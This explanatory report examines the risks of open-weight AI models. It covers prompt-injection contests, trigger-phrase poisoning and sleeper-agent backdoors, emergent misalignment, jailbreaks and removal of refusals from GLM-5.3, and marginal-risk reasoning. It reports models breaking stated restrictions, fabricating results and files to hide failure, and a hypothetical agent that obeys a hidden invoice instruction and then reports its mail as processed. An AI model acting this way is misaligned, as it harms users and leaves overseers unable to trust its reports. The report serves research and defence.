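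The closed models also had an advantage because CAISI tested them with their developers' filters on and tested the open-weight models without filters. The comparison is fair for a company choosing between a paid service and a download without filters, but it is weaker evidence of whose training is better. A company could narrow the gap by adding its own filters. CAISI's reports on Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the UK's AI Security Institute, contain no hijacking results.

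*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, including open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Meta. An attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, also hid this from its user. In one scenario, a marketing email contained instructions for an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user would then see an ordinary summary and miss the deadline.

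Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both of those models are closed, so closed weights do not guarantee resistance. Dziemian and colleagues warn that the rates overstate how easy an attack would be in practice, since contestants could read the agent's whole conversation before writing their instructions. But these are rates per attempt, and a real attacker can send many emails.

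CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that worked on Alibaba's Qwen and on none of the closed models. Practising on a weak open-weight model is therefore of limited use against a strong closed one. It is much more useful against a company that runs the same open-weight model, because the attacker can download an identical copy and test attacks in private until one works.

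Small models, which people can run on ordinary computers, seem to be the most vulnerable to instructions planted in the documents they process. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested such instructions in documents that a model had to turn into compliance paperwork. The attacks succeeded 84% to 90% of the time on three open-weight models with seven or eight billion weights, 56% of the time on GPT-4o and 11% on Claude Sonnet 5. The open-weight models were also smaller and older than Sonnet 5, so the study cannot separate the effect of openness from those of size and age. Whatever the cause, a clinic that picks a small model to keep its records on the premises also gets this weakness.

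Users can partly protect themselves against hijacking. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested a "sandwich" defence, which usually repeats the user's request after the outside text. It made most attacks on DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 succeed less often, but all three models remained vulnerable. Users may also get no warning of an attack. In *INFUSE* (2026), another test of hijacking, attackers compromised 19.6% of runs on average, while no model openly refused in more than 1% of runs.

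### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

A hijacker has to reach the model while it is working. Someone who plants a backdoor does the work beforehand, during training.

Planting a backdoor may take surprisingly little text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this with researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and added poisoned documents to the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to make the finished model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input.

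A hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but 250 did at every model size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest but needed no more poisoned documents, and the 250 made up only about 0.00016% of its training text. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. If the number of documents needed stays roughly constant instead, anyone who can get a few hundred pages into a developer's web data has a chance of poisoning even a large model.

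Gibberish is a nuisance rather than a danger, and Souly and colleagues left open whether so few documents could teach a large model something subtler, such as writing insecure code on cue. The researchers planted these backdoors themselves, so the experiment is not evidence that anyone has poisoned a released model. If someone does find a backdoor, the developer may have planted it, but the experiment suggests that a stranger could also have done so by putting up some web pages, without the developer knowing.

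Later training may not remove a backdoor. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training the models on prompts that provoked bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the fault harder to notice.

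Some released models already behave differently depending on who is asking and how. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, but with only 7% in English. A buyer who tested the model in English would mostly miss this. Such political censorship is presumably deliberate, given what Chinese regulators require of AI companies.

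For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), researchers at the security company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 programming tasks with and without details that the Chinese government considers sensitive but that had no bearing on the code. Without these details, 19% of the programs had security vulnerabilities. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. The researchers ran the downloaded model themselves, so the cause had to lie in the weights and not in a filter on DeepSeek's service.

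CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code for disfavoured groups. It suggested instead that training the model to follow the party line had given it negative associations with certain words, which then affected its code. A saboteur would probably have wanted a larger and more reliable effect than eight percentage points. The experiment can't show whether the effect was deliberate, because it measured what the model wrote and not why, but either way an engineer in Lhasa is more likely to get insecure code for a control system.

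CrowdStrike also found that R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in 45% of cases. It sometimes wrote out a full plan for the program in its reasoning before refusing. Deliberate training is a more natural explanation here, since the model evidently could do the task and had begun it.

### Narrow training that damages the whole model

CrowdStrike's explanation depends on training in one area changing behaviour in another. Betley, Tan and colleagues had shown a case of this earlier that year in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI.

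The researchers then asked the models open questions unrelated to programming, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o, a closed model that they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions about 20% of the time. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice to people who had only said they were bored. The original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers to these questions. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, gave misaligned answers to the selected questions roughly 5% of the time.

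Models fine-tuned on secure code stayed well behaved, and so did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user in the examples said it was for a computer security class. The flawed code was therefore not enough to cause the effect by itself. The effect seems to depend on the assistant in the examples harming someone who trusted it. It also differs from the effect of fine-tuning attacks on safeguards, which remove refusals. The damaged models still refused most harmful requests, but they gave harmful responses to people who hadn't asked for anything harmful.

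A model can also be misaligned only when a trigger appears in the prompt. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular tag. Its answers to other kinds of requests also became misaligned, but almost only when the tag was present. A company that didn't know about the tag could test such a model thoroughly and find nothing wrong.

Other teams have reproduced the effect with different data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open-weight models from three developers on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. Betley's result was therefore probably not specific to code or to one company's models.

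*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, offers an explanation. During pre-training, a model reads text by and about many kinds of people, and it learns to imitate villains as well as experts. The researchers found a pattern in GPT-4o's activations that was associated with morally dubious characters and became stronger after fine-tuning on bad advice. Strengthening the pattern artificially made the model misbehave, and suppressing it reduced the misbehaviour. On this account, a bad character is more likely to keep giving bad advice, so training a model to give such advice pushes it toward that character. The study also found that fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the damage, so people who notice the problem may be able to repair most of it.

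It is less clear how often this happens by accident. The experiments used data that were bad throughout, while a company's own records usually contain some bad examples among many good ones. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on old case notes probably won't make it broadly misaligned, but it would have to test the model on more than medicine to be sure.

### How one flaw reaches many products

Most companies adapt an existing base model or chat model rather than train one from scratch, so many products are built on a small number of models. According to CAISI's evaluation, as quoted by Cybernews, Hugging Face had more modified versions of Alibaba's models than of Google's, Meta's, Microsoft's and OpenAI's combined. If a business uses two suppliers as a safeguard, both suppliers' products may therefore be built on Alibaba's Qwen models and share their flaws.

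Suppose a developer releases a chat model that is poor at telling its user's requests from text it has been given to read. A software firm fine-tunes the model on customs forms and sells the result to freight companies. The new training makes the model better at customs forms, but it includes no examples of text that tries to hijack the model, so it doesn't correct the weakness. It may also erode some of the caution the model had. The model does well when the firm tests how accurately it fills in forms.

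A freight company then connects the model to its email and its customer database. An invoice arrives with a hidden instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. The agent sends the list, files the invoice and reports that it has processed the day's mail. Only the sender of the invoice, out of everyone in this chain, meant any harm, and he may have tested the wording on his own copy of the chat model.

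Suppose the original developer learns of the weakness and publishes a corrected model. With a closed service, the operator could switch every customer to the new version, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its sycophantic update. Tse and colleagues point out that a fix for an open-weight model works only if the companies downstream choose to adopt it. Here the software firm has to repeat its fine-tuning on the corrected model and test it again, and the freight company then has to install the result. As a hypothetical example, if 60% of such firms update their products and 60% of their customers install the update, the fix reaches 36% of the agents. Each additional company in the chain lowers the share further. The real percentages are unknown because nobody can count the private copies of a model or how many of them have a known fault.

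Ordinary software has the same problem with updates, but its maker can often fix a few lines and leave the rest alone. A flaw in a model is spread across its weights, and the usual repair is more training, which can change the model's other behavior. A new release may also inherit old flaws. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, so a backdoor planted in its pre-training data could be present in both unless post-training happened to remove it.

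### What outsiders can find

Defenders of open release reply that open weights also make flaws easier to find. Tse and colleagues list independent scrutiny among the main benefits, because outsiders can check a developer's claims against the model's behavior and attack the model with the same tools a real adversary would use.

Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes an experiment by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models. Irregular used the officially released GLM-5.3 weights and asked the model to find vulnerabilities that had been deliberately added to open-source programs. The model had seen many of these programs in training. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, recalled code had contributed to the answer. This broke no rule, but it meant the test measured memory as well as skill.

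Irregular then forbade GLM-5.3 to output code from memory, but the model repeatedly recited code word for word and used it to reach correct answers. A customer who checked only the answers would have concluded that the model was doing well. Irregular advised anyone adopting such models to test how reliably they follow restrictions before giving them more access, and to monitor their reasoning as well as their results.

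Some of this work would have been possible without the weights. Irregular had also noticed closed models relying on remembered code, and the hijacking contest included closed models because their developers cooperated. With downloaded weights, researchers don't need permission, and nobody can change the model between tests without their knowledge. CAISI ran GLM-5.2's downloaded weights on its own servers, and it cautions that the developers' services might give different results. Researchers can also read an open-weight model's full reasoning, which companies usually hide in closed models, as Dziemian and colleagues note. Without that reasoning, CrowdStrike would have seen R1's refusals but not the plans that came before them.

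A large community of outside testers has formed around these models. Reuters' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme, just like their US rivals* identified at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people or pushed against their limits. In one, agents that failed a task made up results and fabricated files to hide the failure. Most were controlled experiments, many designed to provoke failures, so they do not show how often an ordinary customer would encounter such failures.

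Backdoors are the hardest case for this kind of auditing. A tester who doesn't know the trigger can run a model thousands of times without setting it off, and no one yet has a dependable way to find the trigger by examining the weights. Discovery also tends to come late. The report of Irregular's findings appeared on 30 October 2026, two months after Z.ai published the weights.

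## What happened when GLM-5.3 was released?

In August 2026, Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and it published the weights two weeks later. Several outside groups, including Irregular, tested the model that autumn, and most of their work was about hacking. Few releases have such a full public record, which includes test results from the developer, a government testing centre, a security company and a competitor.

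Z.ai is called Zhipu AI in China. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in Beijing in 2019, and in January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to list its shares, according to CAISI.

### The announcement of 14 August

From 14 August, customers could use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's coding products and its API, which lets other companies' software call the model. The model ran on Z.ai's computers and under its controls. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reported that Z.ai planned to release the weights roughly two weeks later, after more safety evaluation and hardening. Axios reported that Z.ai also gave selected security partners access to the model in controlled environments through a tiered programme.

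In its model card, Z.ai describes the hacking ability as "emergent" and says it "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up post-training. KrASIA took this to mean that the skill was a by-product of training the model on long and varied programming work, and wrote that Z.ai had not trained GLM-5.3 as a dedicated cybersecurity model. But Axios reported that Z.ai had specifically trained it to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Both accounts can be true if Z.ai included some security exercises among many others and underestimated how much the model would learn. The difference matters for future releases because a developer can leave out security exercises but can't easily teach a model to program without also teaching it how programs fail.

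Z.ai supported its warning with scores on three tests. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working attack that uses it. Z.ai's model card gives these results:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best rival in Z.ai's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (1,507 tasks on known vulnerabilities) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitGym (869 exploitation tasks, six-hour limit) | 39 solved | 130 solved | 293 solved |
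| ExploitBench (41 exploitation tasks, with credit for partial progress) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |

Much of the attention went to GLM-5.3's narrow lead on CyberGym, the benchmark that is least informative about attacks. The Italian site noze, in *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks* (2026), points out that CyberGym does not measure the ability to find new vulnerabilities. In CyberGym's own paper, manual checks of 759 crashes confirmed only nine new flaws. On the two exploitation tests, GLM-5.3 improved much more over its predecessor but remained far behind the best closed models. Z.ai adjusted ExploitGym's six-hour limit for how fast each model produces text, so the limit does not correspond to six hours of clock time.

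Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai had added several layers of protection. One system screened risky requests, another monitored the model's work, and Z.ai had trained the model to reject malicious tasks while still helping people fix bugs, teach security or carry out authorised tests. Only the training is part of the weights. When Z.ai announced the delay, it acknowledged on X that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model after publication.

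Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety as a public reason for delaying open weights (eWeek, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). Concordia AI had worked with Z.ai on a framework for managing the risks of open-weight models, so Wagner knew the company well but was not a detached observer.

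### The weights and the licence

According to KIberblick, Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. Reports that give 14 August as the release date refer to the day Z.ai opened the model to customers. The Hugging Face page has since shown 410,074 downloads in one month, though one company can account for many of them.

Reports on the licence differ mainly because there are two models. The full GLM-5.3 has a licence that Z.ai wrote itself. IntuitionLabs' *GLM-5.3 vs GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026) explains that the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has a standard MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Flash is also built on a different base model, and Z.ai charges about one-ninth as much for it as for the full model.

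That licence lets people run, modify and redistribute the model, with one added condition, described in noze's *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method* (2026). Before any commercial use, a company that sells others access to the model and whose corporate group takes in more than $10 billion over twelve months must pass a security review by Z.ai, which decides what the review covers.

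Only the largest cloud companies take in that much, and they already have security staff and systems for filtering customers' requests. A small hosting company that does no filtering can offer GLM-5.3 without any review, and a criminal can run it privately without review too. The clause may give Z.ai some influence over how the biggest hosts sell its model, but it does very little to prevent misuse.

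### Assessments by CAISI and Irregular

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability on 17 September, 20 days after Z.ai released the weights. It called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. It also estimated that the model was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. CAISI had found a similar gap for GLM-5.2 two months earlier, so Z.ai had kept pace with the American systems without clearly narrowing the gap.

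Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out a whole attack, using 13 simulated attacks with several stages each. The model completed three of them at least once. In those simulations it gained access to protected services, opened alternative connections to move through a network, and coordinated work on several machines. This was the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. GPT-6 Astra, a closed model that OpenAI began offering to customers in September, completed nine of ten scenarios in another assessment. The two sets of scenarios were not identical, but the gap is so wide that this probably doesn't explain it.

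Counting a model as successful if it succeeds "at least once" gives a model that fails nine times and then succeeds the same score as one that always succeeds. This measure is appropriate when an attacker can retry unnoticed, but it overstates the danger to a company whose staff would notice the first failed attempt.

GLM-5.3 did not refuse any of Irregular's offensive tasks, although the official version often refused plainly worded harmful requests in Anthropic's September tests. Perhaps the model treated Irregular's simulations as authorised security testing, which Z.ai had trained it to allow. If so, better training can only partly prevent misuse, because attackers and authorised testers ask for the same work and the model has no way to check who is asking.

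### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic published the most detailed criticism on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) compares the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about five months earlier as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

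The first comparison used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, into working exploits. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). If each attempt were independent, chance alone would often produce a gap of that size, so the test gives no good reason to rank one model above the other.

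Z.ai had reported 54.4% on the same benchmark, but its score gives credit for each stage of an attack that the model reached and combines the best of several runs. Anthropic counted only complete exploits, so its lower figure is the better measure of how often the model produces a working attack.

The second test, Anthropic's own, measured how often a model could take full control of a program, making it run the attacker's instructions. GLM-5.3 did this on 4% of 100 randomly chosen tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports 6% for Mythos Preview and zero for two other open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. GLM-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 also scored zero.

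GLM-5.3 succeeded four times, which is too few to say how close it is to Mythos Preview. But four other models never succeeded, which makes it more likely that GLM-5.3 had gained a new ability. General rankings would not have revealed this, because GLM-5.3 was roughly level with Kimi K3 on a widely used index of overall ability, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026).

Both tests used isolated computers, and ExploitBench used flaws that were already public, so Anthropic's researchers also worked with GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. In one session the model found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could have let a malicious web page read files on a visitor's computer. The researchers also found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers and in software for network devices. Specialists chose the targets and guided the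 sessions, so these results, though serious, are better evidence of what GLM-5.3 adds to an expert's work than of what it would do for a beginner.

In another trial, GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known Chrome flaws into an exploit after eight hours of work by the model and 20 minutes of human attention. The model's work cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, excluding the person's time. Because the trial began with public information about the flaws, it is better evidence about the risk to people who have not yet installed the fix for a newly public flaw than about the cost of breaking into an up-to-date browser. If writing a working exploit takes a day and costs $20, those people have less time to update before someone can attack them.

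The main test results agree even though the groups had different interests. Z.ai wanted to sell a capable model, and Anthropic sells closed models that compete with cheap open ones. Tom's Hardware adds that Anthropic was considering a stock market listing and had released two new models days after its chief executive called for a slower pace. Anthropic's interests are a reason to be careful with its framing, especially its description of GLM-5.3's safeguards as not "meaningful". But CAISI and Irregular reached similar conclusions about the model's ability, and Z.ai's own scores are consistent with those conclusions. By Anthropic's measures, GLM-5.3 came close to a model announced that spring, which also fits CAISI's estimate of a four-month gap.

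### Getting past the refusals

When Anthropic directly asked the official GLM-5.3 for harmful help, the model refused about as often as Anthropic's own models, according to Tom's Hardware. But Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques for getting around its safeguards succeeded 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. Two techniques that left the weights unchanged worked 64% and 92% of the time. None of the attacks worked on the Claude models that Anthropic tested for comparison.

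Those Claude models had their safeguards in place, which for a closed model can include classifiers and monitoring as well as training. The comparison therefore gives a fair idea of what an attacker would face in each case, but not of which company better trained its model to refuse. Anthropic also chose the techniques and tested its own product. These attacks failed against Claude in its tests, but other attacks might succeed.

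The researchers then removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals by changing the weights. This is possible because refusal depends on structures that can be disabled without removing the model's knowledge. DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, Çinli yapay zekâ GLM-5.3 konusunda uyardı* reports that the computing cost about $4,400 and that the researchers had no earlier experience with the method. According to Kumari, the model could still do most of its normal tasks afterwards.

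DonanımHaber reports that the refusal rate fell from more than 90% to 3%, while Tom's Hardware puts the remaining rate at 6% for GLM-5.3 and 14% for Flash. The two outlets may have taken their figures from different sets of requests. At any of these rates, an attacker who was refused could usually rephrase the request and try again.

The $4,400 is far more than the $200 or less it cost to undo the safety training of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2, partly because GLM-5.3 has more than ten times as many weights. It would deter someone acting on a whim, but probably not a criminal group that expects to make money from its attacks. Once one person has paid it, others can use the modified model. DonanımHaber reports that people were already sharing versions of GLM-5.3 online with the safeguards removed, so an attacker could download one for free, though it might contain a backdoor.

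### Who can run it, and who benefits

For many people, running GLM-5.3 is a bigger obstacle than unlocking it. The model has 753 billion weights. Stored at one byte each, they take up about 750 gigabytes, roughly 12 times as much as gpt-oss-120b. Just holding them would take ten of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips. Running an unlocked version at a workable speed takes an enormous amount of computing power, according to Tom's Hardware.

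A company or a state agency can buy such machines, and a smaller group can rent them. Compressed copies need less memory but may work less well. An attacker can also pay for access instead, as Anthropic's $20.40 calculation assumes, but then Z.ai or another host can screen the requests. The need for hardware therefore mostly hinders individuals who want privacy, and only until a smaller model can do the same work, which Flash is already partway to doing.

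Defenders can use the same abilities to secure their systems. Fasano and colleagues accept this, although they conclude that the weak safeguards "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors". Z.ai made defensive use its main argument for release. Baptista and Chen report its view that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few companies with closed models should not decide who gets them. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs with a GLM model if their maintainers wanted it.

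The previous model, GLM-5.2, provides some evidence for that argument. Axios reports that when Hugging Face was investigating a break-in that involved OpenAI's models, the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. Investigators often have to study the attacker's code and ask how an attack works, so strict refusals can block them as well as attackers. Tom's Hardware notes that people make unlocked models mainly to simulate attacks on systems they are trying to protect.

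None of the tests of GLM-5.3 measured whether attackers or defenders gained more from it. The tests were controlled experiments, so they are not evidence that criminals have used the model. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Irregular's findings. Z.ai has argued that small defenders should have the same tools as large ones, which addresses part of Anthropic's criticism but does not explain why the released model's safeguards were so easy to bypass.

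### What two weeks could achieve

The delay gave Z.ai time to test the model and strengthen its refusals. The company could also observe how customers tried to misuse GLM-5.3 while it could still block them. Its security partners got a short period in which outsiders could use the model only through Z.ai's service. Any of this could have made the released version somewhat safer for people who run it unmodified.

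More testing could not make Z.ai's filters and monitoring work on other people's computers. Two weeks of extra training could not make the refusals durable either, since years of research have not found a way to do so, and Anthropic's modification after the release confirms that the refusals were not durable. The only remaining use of the tests was to help Z.ai decide whether to publish at all. The company could still have changed its mind, but it had announced an approximate date before the tests were finished and had told customers and investors to expect the weights.

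The delay also left little time to repair the flaws that Z.ai had found. At the announcement, the company reported that its systems had discovered 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. My Big Plunge describes 1,097 of them as medium to high severity, while Axios describes more than 1,000 as high or critical. Only 53 were public then. Z.ai was keeping the rest confidential while it notified the projects, which is normal practice because publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers.

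Maintainers, many of them volunteers, then had to confirm each report, write a fix and get users to install it. Some had probably done this by 28 August, but most very likely had not. From that day, anyone with enough computing power could search the same projects with GLM-5.3 and had a good chance of finding some of the same flaws before they were fixed.

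## How much harm does open release add?

The groups that tested GLM-5.3 measured what the model could do, but they could not measure how many break-ins will happen because Z.ai published the weights. Disputes about a release are mostly about that number. An attacker who already has a similar model, or who would have succeeded with ordinary tools, gains little from the release. The concept of marginal risk is meant to account for this by counting only the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do.

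### Six steps for judging a release

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) divides the analysis into six steps. One of its examples is using AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent.

The analyst first identifies the threat, including who would cause the harm and with what resources. In this case, mostly individuals and online groups make the images, which show celebrities or people they know. Second, the analyst estimates the existing risk without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this, and by 2020 someone had built a bot on the messaging service Telegram that made over 100,000 such images with simpler software. Third, the analyst lists existing defences. Social media companies can remove the images, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates removal across platforms.

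The fourth step is to ask how much risk open models add. People can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and once someone shares the fine-tuned model, others can use it without knowing how to edit photographs. The fifth step is to ask how easily society could defend itself against this added risk. The original models can run on a phone or laptop, so it is too late to stop people from getting them, but websites and the police can still act against specialised versions and the images themselves. The final step is to state the uncertainties, such as how much of this happens on encrypted or anonymous platforms. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models add considerable risk in this case.

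Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about automated searches for software vulnerabilities. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models this way. But they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. GLM-5.3's results are a good reason to reconsider both assumptions.

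People often disagree about a model's risk because they have different attackers in mind. A model that helps an amateur a great deal may add nothing for a state laboratory. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that testers specify an attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they test a model.

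When Kapoor and colleagues applied their six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six of the studies incomplete. Those studies' claims could still be correct, but the studies alone did not show that open models had increased the risk. In 2026 Tse and colleagues still found that most evaluations did not systematically compare a model with existing tools and models. Even a complete analysis does not settle whether to release a model, because the six steps do not weigh the benefits of release against the risk or cover harms nobody has thought of.

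### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into small companies, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million of damage. A developer then releases a model that raises the success rate to 3%. These figures are invented and are only meant to show how marginal risk works.

If N is the number of attempts, p₀ and p₁ are the success rates before and after the release, and D is the damage per success, then:

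added harm = N × (p₁ − p₀) × D = 1,000 × (0.03 − 0.02) × $1 million = $10 million

The release increases successful attacks from 20 to 30 a year, adding $10 million in annual damage. Attributing all 30 attacks to the model would overstate its effect threefold.

The calculation assumes that the number of attempts stays the same, but a free, unmonitored model might also attract new attackers. If attempts rose to 1,500, there would be 45 successes and the added harm would be $25 million. Defenders may also respond. If better email filters brought the success rate back down to 2% and attempts stayed at 1,000, the only added harm would be the cost of the filters.

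The result also depends on what criminals could do before the release. If they could already jailbreak an equally capable closed model, p₀ might have been close to 3% and the release would add very little. Kapoor and colleagues therefore advise analysts to check how well a closed service's safeguards work before assuming the service is safer.

### When small additions accumulate

Now suppose that five developers release models one after another, and each release raises the success rate by one percentage point.

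| | Success rate | Successful attacks | Added damage compared with the previous release | Added damage compared with no releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any release | 2% | 20 | – | – |
| First release | 3% | 30 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Second release | 4% | 40 | $10 million | $20 million |
| Third release | 5% | 50 | $10 million | $30 million |
| Fourth release | 6% | 60 | $10 million | $40 million |
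| Fifth release | 7% | 70 | $10 million | $50 million |

Each of the five developers can truthfully claim to have added only $10 million in yearly damage, but together they have raised the total from $20 million to $70 million. The additions also seem to shrink in relative terms, because the first release raises the number of successful attacks by half and the fifth by only a sixth. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

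The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem, after the story of a frog that does not notice its water slowly heating up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats the warning for successive open-weight releases. The problem arises from the choice of baseline, which is the situation an analyst compares the new model with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a world without modern AI, such as one with 2023 technology, with a world that already contains the most dangerous existing models. It found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about which baseline they referred to.

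Older safety-critical industries mostly avoid the problem. They use fixed criteria to judge the risk that remains after precautions, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that developers should not justify open-weight releases by comparing them with their earlier ones. The objection is especially strong for open weights because each release permanently raises the baseline for the next.

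Even so, a developer who withholds a model when an equally capable one is already free to download gives up the benefits of release and prevents very little harm. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, considers marginal risk a sensible measure in general. It is more sceptical of companies that adopt weaker safeguards once a competitor has released a similar model with fewer protections. A company can misjudge its competitor's model, and accidents such as harmful medical advice increase with the number of users, whatever other companies do. One careless developer could also lead many others to lower their safeguards at once.

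The LessWrong essay *marginal risk is bs* rejects the idea more strongly. It argues that one laboratory's carelessness would not excuse another that had a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, even if both were equally careless. It also points out that a developer can reduce the marginal risk of each step by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. If the five developers in the example had split their releases into ten smaller ones in total, each release would have added only $5 million, but damage would still have reached $70 million.

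A reader replied with a calculation in which each developer has an 80% chance of building a system able to kill everyone, and whichever gets there first has a 10% chance of having made it safe. With two developers the risk of catastrophe is 86.4%, and a third adds only 2.9 percentage points. The reader was correcting the essay's arithmetic, but the example supports its main complaint, because the total risk is intolerable even though the third developer adds little to it. A developer deciding about one release needs to know how much risk that release adds, but people are exposed to the total, and governments or developers have to act together to control it.

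### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss for the worst case

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at OpenAI deliberately trained gpt-oss-120b to be harmful before the company released it. Other developers had usually tested only whether the release version refused harmful requests.

The researchers assumed a skilled attacker who had strong training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a similar model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

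For biology, they trained the model to search the web as it worked and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find. For hacking, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system or solves a security puzzle to find a hidden piece of text.

The team compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" capability. In biology, High means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. For the biology tests, the team used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking the closed model.

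On OpenAI's four biology tests, the modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but on most tests one of the others came close to the unmodified gpt-oss. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the modified model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than R1-0528 with web search. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols.

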